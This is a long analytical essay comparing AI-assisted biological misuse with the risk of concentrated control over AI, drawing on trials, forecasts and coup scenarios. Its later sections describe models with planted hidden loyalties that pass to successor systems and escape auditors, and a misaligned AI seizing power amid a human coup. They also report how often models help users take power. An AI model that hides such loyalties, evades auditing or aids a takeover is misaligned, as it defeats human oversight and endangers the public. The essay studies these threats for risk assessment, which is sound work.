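# Comparing biological and cyber misuse of AI with the risk of concentrated control over AI

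## The two kinds of risk and what a comparison is for

Artificial intelligence (AI) can endanger people through misuse and through concentrated control. Misuse includes biological attacks, in which an AI system helps someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen, and cyberattacks, in which it helps someone break into computers or disable them. Control is concentrated when a few people, companies or states direct the most capable AI systems and others cannot check them. Governments, AI developers and charitable funders have to divide limited money and attention between the two risks. Some measures against misuse, such as limiting who may use a powerful model, also give more control to whoever sets the limits. Analysts have therefore tried to weigh the two risks against each other, and their results depend heavily on how they define them.

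### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, most writers on AI risk sorted the dangers into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this left out a third kind, which they called structural.

An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse risk is the risk that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones a woman's voice and phones her parents for money. Structural risk is the risk of harm from the way AI changes incentives and the distribution of power, even if no single act is wrongful. For example, a retail chain's software might predict demand better with every sale it records. The biggest chain then gets the best predictions, smaller shops close, and the town ends up with one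 seller, even though the software worked and nobody broke a law. Zwetsloot and Dafoe include monopolistic markets, lost jobs and eroded privacy among their examples of structural risk.

They tell the kinds of risk apart by imagining that one person had behaved differently. If a better-motivated user or a more careful engineer would have removed most of the risk, the case is misuse or an accident. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. Their example is the railways of 1914. On one reading of how the First World War began, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so defensive moves by nervous states helped to start a war even though the trains ran as designed. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example works better as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof of it.

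An accident can also have several kinds of causes, including market and career pressure. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off that brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

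Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind and contributed to a newer version of the scheme. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misuse, misalignment (the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. It keeps the 2019 test for structural risks but leaves them out of its plan, because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that no developer can supply. That is a reasonable division of labour for a company, but it leaves much of the danger from concentrated control for others to address.

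### Three forms of concentrated control

"Power concentration" covers at least three situations, which differ in how they come about and in what would count as evidence for them.

Power seizure is the deliberate use of AI by a person or small group to take power unlawfully. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on the effects of very rapid AI progress, describes how this could happen in a country with an automated army. A coup normally needs soldiers who obey, but once AI systems do the soldiers' work, plotters need only control those systems. They could do so through, for example, political subversion, a hidden backdoor, instructions planted by insiders, or a cyberattack. The plotters might be a foreign enemy, staff at the companies that build the systems, or leaders already in office. Shah and colleagues describe more generally how a bad actor who can automate actions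 in the real world depends less on other people, who then lose the chance to refuse.

Economic and political power can also concentrate gradually, without any plot. The same 2025 paper gives a toy model in which an economy's size follows the curve $E(t) = e^{t^n}$ and group A is further along this curve than group B. If $n = 1$, growth is exponential and the ratio between the two economies stays constant. If $n$ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises and the ratio widens. With $n = 2$ and a lead of 0.1 units of time, the ratio is $e^{(t+0.1)^2 - t^2} = e^{0.2t + 0.01}$. A's economy is then 1.2 times the size of B's at $t = 1$, 2.7 times at $t = 5$ and 7.5 times at $t = 10$, although both follow the same curve. The model leaves out trade, copied technology and everything else that lets followers catch up. It shows that a small lead could grow large without foul play, but it doesn't estimate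 how likely that is.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, measures market concentration in every layer on one index and finds that it rises upstream, from the models towards their inputs. The step from market concentration to political control is still an inference. It rests on the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that a firm that dominates its market can afford to buy political influence and has good reason to want it, and that the influence then helps to protect its dominance. Rose Hadshar, who studies the question at the research group Forethought, expects the routes to combine. In Qureshi's summary of Hadshar's interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, people who have lost their economic power resist less and people who cannot tell what is going on fail to notice, which makes a power grab easier.

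The third form is control over who may use the best models. A developer or a government can restrict a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), or only its riskiest functions, to users it has approved, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) accepts that more capable systems could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and understands why people worried about this want to centralise access. But Konwinski objects that this lets a handful of private companies decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. Konwinski proposes a shared research commons with enough resources to compete, and explicitly does not call for unconditional openness. The article is an opinion piece, and more a warning about a trend than a measurement of it.

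Biological misuse, cyber misuse and concentrated control are not catastrophic by definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts disaster from concentration still has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Wide access is not automatically safe either, since it raises the problem of who monitors all those users. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs offer a stricter definition, which requires that someone gains power (acquisition), others lose theirs (disempowerment), and the arrangement becomes hard to undo (entrenchment). By that standard, a company that vets the users of its best model has met the first condition at most. The third condition is close to what other writers call lock-in, a political or economic order that has become very hard to reverse, and it is much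 of the reason analysts compare concentrated control with pandemics at all.

### Misuse by the strong

Power seizure is a form of concentrated control, but it is also misuse because someone deliberately uses AI to do harm. It differs from a terrorist attack mainly in how powerful the person responsible is.

In the forum comment *Two different meanings of “misuse”*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes weak actors who gain destructive abilities that defenders cannot match from strong actors who gain a possibly unassailable advantage over everyone else. Training models to refuse dangerous requests helps against weak actors, but does much less against a chief executive or a government with full authority over the system. For strong actors, Shlegeris recommends transparency, because it is harder for a small group to conspire when more people know what is going on. Shlegeris complains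 that people who work on the first problem often talk as if they were also solving the second, which then gets too little effort. Another commenter replied that refusals are still of some use against strong actors. If the ordinary model will not help with a takeover, the executive needs a version without refusals, and a company can put controls around that version.

Whether a comparison counts such a case depends on how it defines the risks. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user causing harm "against the intent of the developer". Suppose the head of an AI company orders its model to help with a coup. If the company's intent is whatever its head wants, this is not misuse. It hardly counts as structural risk either, because that category covers harms nobody intends. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas overlap and leave gaps, as their examples show. They give power in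 the hands of individuals who control AI as an example of misuse, and the lock-in of dictatorships as an example of structural risk.

Other works classify concentrated power differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists it as a systemic risk, meaning a harm that emerges from AI's place in society and that no single actor intended. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes "power centralization" among its socioeconomic risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a section each on biological and cyber misuse, while its part on systemic risks has sections on labour markets and human autonomy but none on concentrated power. AI developers treat at least some power-seeking as misuse by their customers. According to *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how readily language models help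 users who want to shift power, Anthropic's policies forbid assistance with the illegitimate concentration of power. Anyone who combines a figure for "misuse" from one of these works with a figure for "systemic risk" from another may therefore count power seizure twice or leave it out.

Even for biological weapons, the strength of the attacker can change whether developers should publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The usual concern is that terrorists will use such a model to build a bioweapon, which is a reason to keep models closed. But Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, points out that the worst bioweapons probably come from state militaries, which will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes it. If states are the main threat, open models might help defenders more than attackers.

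Ngo would therefore stop asking whether humans or AI systems are in charge and speak instead of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power in illegitimate ways. These range from small coalitions, feared by people who worry about AI being too decentralised, to large ones, feared by those who worry about it being too centralised. The idea suits power seizure very well but fits gradual concentration badly, because power can concentrate gradually without anyone doing anything illegitimate. This is a good reason to keep the structural category.

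### Terms for measuring risk

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Expected loss combines the two into one number by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its severity and adding up the results. Suppose some kind of attack has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people in a given year and a 0.1% chance of killing 10 million. The expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.001 × 10,000,000, or 10,100 deaths. The rarer outcome accounts for 99% of that total, so an error in the 0.1% estimate matters far more than an error in the 10% estimate. Severity is harder to quantify for concentrated control, because lost political freedom can't be measured in deaths.

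The annual hazard is the probability that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened yet. A constant hazard of 1% adds up to a 9.6% chance over ten years ($1 - 0.99^{10}$) and 26% over thirty, so forecasts for different periods need conversion before anyone can set them side by side. (Bengio and colleagues use "hazard" differently, for any event or activity that could cause harm.)

Uplift is how much better someone can do a harmful task with AI than without it. Researchers can measure it by giving one group an AI model and another group only the internet. Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what existing models, tools and information make possible. A new model may give a novice great uplift over a search engine and still add almost no marginal risk if an equally good model is already free to download.

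The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. It depends on the situation as much as on the technology. Pattern-recognition software can spot intruders on a network, but also help them design attacks that escape detection. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that the same system may favour attackers in one field but not in another.

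Uplift and marginal risk are easiest to apply to attacks, where a researcher can set a task and see who completes it. The nearest equivalent for concentrated control is a test like *PowerBench*, which measures how much a model helps someone who seeks to shift power. A comparison needs a measure of whether power ends up concentrated, which *PowerBench* does not provide.

### Three questions, three answers

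People may compare the two risks to learn which is worse, where additional effort would do the most good, or whether guarding against one makes the other worse. The first question depends on the total size of each risk. The second depends on how much a given effort would change each risk, and a huge risk that nobody knows how to reduce may be a poor use of money. The third depends on the side effects of guarding against each risk, which can't be worked out from the size of either one.

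A hypothetical example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that over the next decade a catastrophic attack has a 2% chance of happening and an irreversible concentration of control has a 5% chance, and that each has a severity of 1,000 units. A funder can fund one of two projects that cost the same. The first gets companies that make custom DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which cuts the chance of an attack to 1.5%. The second improves outside oversight of AI developers, which cuts the chance of concentrated control to 4.9%. Separately, a government could restrict the best models to approved users, which would cut the chance of an attack to 1% but raise the chance of concentrated control to 6.5%.

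| Measure | Expected loss from attacks | Expected loss from concentrated control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| DNA screening | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Oversight of developers | 20 | 49 | 69 |
| Restricted access | 10 | 65 | 75 |

Concentrated control is the greater danger here, at 50 compared with 20 for attacks. The funder should still pay for DNA screening, even though it works against the smaller danger. Restricted access does more against attacks than any other measure in the table, but it is the only one that raises the total danger.

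That last result is sensitive to the numbers assumed. If restricted access raised the chance of concentrated control to 5.5% instead of 6.5%, the total would fall to 65 and the policy would do as well as screening. The break-even point is 6%, a rise of one percentage point. The result depends just as much on the assumption that the two outcomes are equally severe. Someone who thinks an irreversible dictatorship is ten times as bad as a catastrophic attack could accept a rise of only a tenth of a percentage point, and nobody can forecast political change that precisely.

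## Biological misuse: from laboratory trials to a probability of catastrophe

The example above assumed a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack. For biological attacks, analysts can't estimate such a figure from the historical record, because no AI-assisted epidemic has happened. Instead, they combine estimates of how many people try to cause an epidemic in a given year, how likely each attempt is to succeed, how many people a successful attack would kill, and how much vaccines and other responses would reduce that number. AI might change all of these, but so far experiments can measure only its effect on the chance of success, and only for some of the steps in an attempt.

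### Attempts, successes and deaths

A hypothetical example shows why that limit matters. Suppose ten groups a year try to start an epidemic and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - (1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance of success per attempt and $n$ is the number of attempts. Here that is $1 - 0.999^{10}$, or about 1% a year. If AI triples each group's chance to 0.3%, the annual chance rises to about 3%. If three times as many groups also try because it has become easier, it rises to about 8.6%, which gives a 59% chance of at least one epidemic over ten years. A laboratory trial could detect the tripled success rate but not the tripled number of attempts, which alone would raise the annual chance by about as much.

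*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the research organisation GovAI, estimates each step of such a chain for an individual or very small group that engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. Righetti starts with the people who could afford the equipment: about 150,000 with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others. He multiplies each group by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also manage the practical side of an attack, and the share who would try in a given year. He then multiplies by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, which he puts at 20%, and by the number of deaths in such an epidemic, for which his central estimate is 2.5 million.

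Righetti estimates that, at baseline, about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack and the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti then considers an AI system that enables an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesise an influenza virus and gives competent help with planning. About 981,000 people could then carry out an attack. Without new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

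In this scenario, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because Righetti thinks people without doctorates are much less likely to try. But the scenario also doubles the rate at which they try, which is a judgement about motive that could not have come from a trial. A rough calculation from Righetti's rounded inputs suggests that without the doubling, the risk would be about 0.6% instead of 1.0%.

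The death figures are medians of very wide ranges, from 1,200 to 305,000 a year in the AI scenario. An expected loss is a mean, which the worst cases raise well above the median. If the estimates follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale), that range implies a mean of nearly 60,000 deaths a year, about four times the median. Righetti's 14,000 is therefore directly comparable with an estimated loss from concentrated control only if that estimate is also a median.

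Righetti's model has no separate term for the response to an outbreak. Its death toll comes from research on natural pandemics, so it already reflects how well societies coped with those. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects little from defence for now, because a pathogen spreads on its own while authorities have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across large populations very quickly. Better early warning could still lower the expected loss without changing the chance of an attack.

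### A trial with 153 novices

The share of novices who could make a virus is one of the least certain numbers in the chain, and until recently almost nobody had tried to measure it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, found the existing studies immature and often speculative. Most public tests on people dealt with written plans or finding information. The few laboratory tests were short or had at most ten participants.

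Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. All the participants took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had the internet alone. Both groups worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without protocols or a teacher. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

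The five tasks together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the middle three. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial gives no sign that AI helped people to finish, but it can't rule out that AI more than doubled their chances.

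The secondary results look somewhat better for AI. With AI, 69% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who came to at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 80% and 63%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 86% probability that AI helped at all.

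So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Amodei writes that Anthropic measured substantial uplift in several relevant areas in mid-2025, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". The trial, which took place in the same months, is consistent with a doubling, but a tripling lies outside both intervals. Both findings could still be right, because an advantage in one part of the process can disappear by the end. In the DNA task, for instance, the AI group first requested materials sooner, but the models often gave wrong answers and the group requested the right materials no more often than the others did.

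How far this result applies to the models of late 2026 depends on why AI helped so little. One cause was the models' mistakes, which newer models probably make less often. Another was that laboratory work depends on manual skill and visual judgment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because people learn sterile technique more easily from a video than from text, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. More accurate text would help less with this. The participants mostly used systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, so this null result is weak evidence about Claude Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2.

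Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. In one respect, though, the trial was easier than a real attempt, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the tasks into a single project. The trial's more lasting lesson is that a model can outscore experts on biology questions without making novices any better at completing laboratory work.

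### What the company thresholds add

AI companies have to judge each new model within weeks, so they rely mostly on faster tests. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons to decide how strong its safeguards should be. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the main obstacle to novel weapons.

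Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the CB-2 threshold. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed that threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

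CB-1 and the Hong trial are compatible, since they concern models more than a year apart and measure different things. "Meaningfully help" has no number attached, so a CB-1 judgement could mean that a novice's chance of success rose from 5% to 6% or from 5% to 25%. Righetti's model needs such a number, and its AI scenario assumes a rise of ten percentage points. The judgement mainly indicates that Anthropic no longer considers it safe to assume that uplift is as low as it was in 2025.

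The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns well-resourced attackers. Anthropic said the CB-2 decision was much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help these attackers. There are few of them, but they start with a better chance of success and might produce something worse than a known virus. In Righetti's model, AI help with discovering new viruses raises expected deaths from 14,000 to 50,000 a year.

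Outsiders struggle to check these decisions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examines the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points to a reliance on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that its reviewers could find dated from May 2026. They ask for new tests and independent assessment.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

Experts can also estimate the final probability directly, without estimating each step in the chain. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on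 the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, as measured by the Virology Capabilities Test.

Most participants did not expect AI to do so well on the test until after 2030. But the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecast for 2028 should then have risen to 1.5%. In a later survey by the same institute, however, the median was again 0.3%. The later survey had different respondents, which may explain some of the gap. People who imagine an impressive test score probably also imagine other abilities, and raise their forecasts to account for all of them.

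For that later survey, which accompanied the Hong trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's main result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, while the virologists expected 30% and 40%. Forecasters have therefore expected AI to do well on virology tests much later than it did, and to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did.

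Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. The median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Such a small change makes sense if they think most of the risk lies in other steps of the chain, or if they expect better models by 2028.

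The forecasters' answers about future trials support the first explanation. Parry and colleagues asked them what the risk would be if, in a repeat of the trial, 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in novices' success would slightly more than double the risk. These numbers fit a model in which a third of the original risk grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest comes from other sources, such as laboratory accidents, trained scientists and states. The forecasters considered such a trial result unlikely, and expected 7% of novices to succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

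Each of the studies counts a different event, so their percentages are less comparable than they look:

| Estimate | Event | Baseline, per year | With AI, per year | What AI is assumed to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, median expert | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | Match a top team on a virology test |
| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% | Raise novices' success fivefold |
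| Righetti | Epidemic from a lone attacker or very small group, at least 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% | Coach novices in laboratory work and planning |
| Righetti's eleven reviewers, median | Same as Righetti | 0.1% | 0.6% | Same as Righetti |

Parry and colleagues count accidents as human-caused, so their figures are not estimates of misuse alone. Righetti excludes accidents and attacks by states but includes much smaller epidemics. The rows are also not independent, because Righetti helped write the 2025 forecasting study, used its answers as evidence for the model, and was a senior author of the Hong trial. Agreement between the medians is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between four independent estimates would be. The medians also don't show how widely forecasters disagreed. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold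 range.

### What safeguards might prevent

Williams and colleagues also asked the experts to suppose that AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. The median estimate of the risk was then 1.25% a year. It fell back to 0.4% if frontier models had to stay proprietary and be protected against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and DNA companies were legally required to screen their customers and orders. If the experts are right, these two measures together would remove nearly nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds, which suggests that money and rules can reduce the danger of biological misuse.

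The estimate assumes that companies keep the safeguards running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the filtering of these chats, which the company disclosed in August. The lapse shows that a safeguard can be missing for a long time even at a company that takes biological risk seriously, though it does not show that anyone sought a weapon.

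One drawback of safeguards is that they can give AI companies more control over who uses their models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company launched that model with almost all biology questions blocked because dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. In November the company released a newer model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply to use Mythos for biomedical research. The experts' first measure would likewise let the owner of each frontier model control access to it. The forecasts include the epidemics this might prevent but have no figure for the added control.

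### Who would want such a weapon

The number of attempts depends on motive, which no laboratory can test. Amodei argues that skill and restraint have so far tended to go together. Someone who can make a dangerous virus probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a stable temperament, so has a lot to lose. There are rare exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs by post, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. A model that could guide an average person through the whole process would give the skill to people who lack the restraint. Amodei worries more about biology than about any other means of mass destruction, but even more about a seizure of power.

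Amodei thinks the best objection is that few people would want this weapon even if they could make it. It might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent men and groups, and takes months of patient work. Righetti reports a related argument that most terrorists want attention for a cause more than the highest possible death toll. Amodei considers lack of motive a flimsy protection, because motives can change, ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have shown great patience, and a single attacker among millions of people over several years would be enough.

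That reply shows that the risk is above zero, which few sceptics would deny. They dispute the rate, and one attacker in twenty years is a very different danger from one in a thousand years. Righetti is one of the few to put numbers on it. Dividing the annual chance of an epidemic by the 20% chance that an attack causes one gives roughly one completed attack every 130 years at baseline and one every 20 years in the AI scenario. Both intervals depend on guesses about how many people per million would try, which Righetti lists among the factors with the weakest evidence.

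Righetti's guesses also go against Amodei's premise. In them, people with doctorates in laboratory biology try about ten times as often per head as science graduates (0.3 per million each year, compared with 0.03). People who know that they could do something may be more likely to consider it. But Amodei's conclusion that novices can become the main danger still holds, even if skilled people are no gentler than anyone else. By a rough calculation from Righetti's inputs, people with doctorates make up about 70% of the capable attackers who would try at baseline, but less than 20% in the AI scenario, because there are so many more graduates and others.

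Recent evidence about intent concerns trained people more than disturbed loners. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support such weapons. "Could support" is a cautious phrase, and ordinary research can look much the same. Anthropic also cites the 2026 threat assessment by US intelligence agencies, which concluded that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical programmes. People in such programmes already have laboratories, colleagues and training, so the relevant uplift is how much AI could speed up or extend work they already know how to do. The Hong trial did not measure this, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience.

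## Concentrated control: estimating a risk without a track record

Researchers could measure part of the biological risk by putting novices in a laboratory. They can't run a similar experiment for a coup, and there are no past cases to count because nobody has yet taken over a country with AI. Estimates of the risk of concentrated control therefore rest on arguments about how it could happen, political history from before AI, and personal judgement. Many writers on the subject don't give a numerical estimate.

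*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the main case for worrying about a deliberate power seizure. The worry is that AI could remove the usual obstacles. It could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, have secret loyalties, and leave a few people with much stronger models than everyone else has. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explained the argument in two podcast interviews, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) and The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He doesn't think that anyone at a leading AI company is planning a coup today.

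### Replacing the people who can refuse

In an ordinary coup, part of the army moves first and hopes that everyone else will accept the result. The plotters can make that first move with very few soldiers, but they need the rest of the army to stay out of the way. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, cites the 60 troops who removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Other units may stand aside because they fear bloodshed, don't know what is happening, or believe that the coup already has support.

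An automated army would remove the need for that cooperation, but Davidson argues that this is true only if AI replaces soldiers and officials completely instead of making them more productive. A general strike wouldn't stop such a coup, because AI systems could do the strikers' jobs. Davidson's simplest scenario begins with a US president who demands that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson isn't sure this would be illegal, because the US has never had such an army and hasn't legislated for one.

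Seizing power with an automated army would require machines that match human soldiers, armed forces that field them in large numbers, and machines that obey a person rather than the law. Drones already make a big difference in some wars, but Davidson describes fully replacing ground troops as a much more advanced capability. 80,000 Hours quotes a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030, though one such weapon is far short of an automated army.

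The evidence about obedience comes from chatbots. In the *PowerBench* tests, 24 language models refused an average of 23.6% of requests to help the user take power from someone else. The refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society, so the models usually gave some help even against a society. The requests named no method, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so models might refuse more often if asked to help with an actual coup. But a ruler who controls a model's training could remove the refusals.

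*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilian control of the state could fail, notes that rulers have always both needed and feared their armed forces. AI gives the state more capacity but also makes the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. A president who relies on AI instead of generals may depend on the head of an AI company, who could refuse to help or try to take power.

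### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to work as intended but secretly serves a particular person or group. Davidson thinks the staff who shape a model's behaviour in the last stages of training are best placed to insert one. This would be easier if the model's testers joined the plot, or if the training staff could read the test code and train the model to pass. This is one reason to keep the work of the training and testing teams separate.

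A single model with a secret loyalty could not do much by itself. In Davidson's scenario, AI systems do most of the research that produces the next generation of AI, so such a model can pass its loyalty on to its successors and eventually to the AI systems the military uses. This requires that AI has largely taken over AI research, that the loyalty survives each transfer, and that no auditor finds it.

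Researchers have trained models to pursue hidden objectives, though 80,000 Hours describes these objectives as very basic and easy to detect. Auditors could look for more sophisticated ones by testing a model in many situations, examining its internal workings or searching its training data. They might still fail if a company gave them too little access, or if the company's AI was much better than their tools for inspecting it.

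The transfer into weapons looks like the weakest step. Davidson expects a modern military to use hundreds of specialised systems rather than one general-purpose model commanding every drone. The loyal model would have to help design these systems so that the plotters controlled the whole arrangement. Contractors would review the designs, and the military would already be looking for sabotage by Chinese spies. Davidson says this might be too hard.

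The plotters would also have to trust their own AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters couldn't easily use other people to keep the AI under control. That danger might deter a cautious plotter. It also means that the risks of a human coup and an AI takeover overlap, so analysts can't simply add them.

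### Exclusive access

A small group with far better AI than its opponents could also gain an advantage in political strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. Davidson expects the largest gap to come from automating AI research. Perhaps a thousand leading researchers drive progress in AI methods today. A company that could run millions of automated researchers might get far ahead of its rivals before anyone outside understood what had happened.

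This requires a large lead that lasts for some time, and outsiders who don't know about it or can't respond. Part of the evidence is that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public, and Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos show that a developer can also limit access to a released model. A few companies also dominate AI hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

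These figures show that a few companies would be in a position to keep an advantage to themselves, but not that any of them has an advantage large enough to overpower a government. The three cloud companies compete with one another and sell computing capacity to others. If automated research speeds up progress only modestly, slower developers can catch up, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges.

### The gradual route

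*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that doesn't require anyone to plot. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, through votes and purchases, and because these systems can't function without human work. Their dependence on human work is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

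Their main example is the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and for more than a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. People have money because their work is useful, and companies make what people want because people can pay for it. If AI does the work more cheaply, that money goes to the owners of AI instead. A company that insists on human workers loses business to competitors that use AI. Young people and employers then have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace, which speeds up the change.

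The effects could spread to politics. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. The companies that pay those taxes could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, much as Zingales expects of dominant firms. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but have less and less say, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food. Living standards could rise throughout relative disempowerment, so people might not notice it in time.

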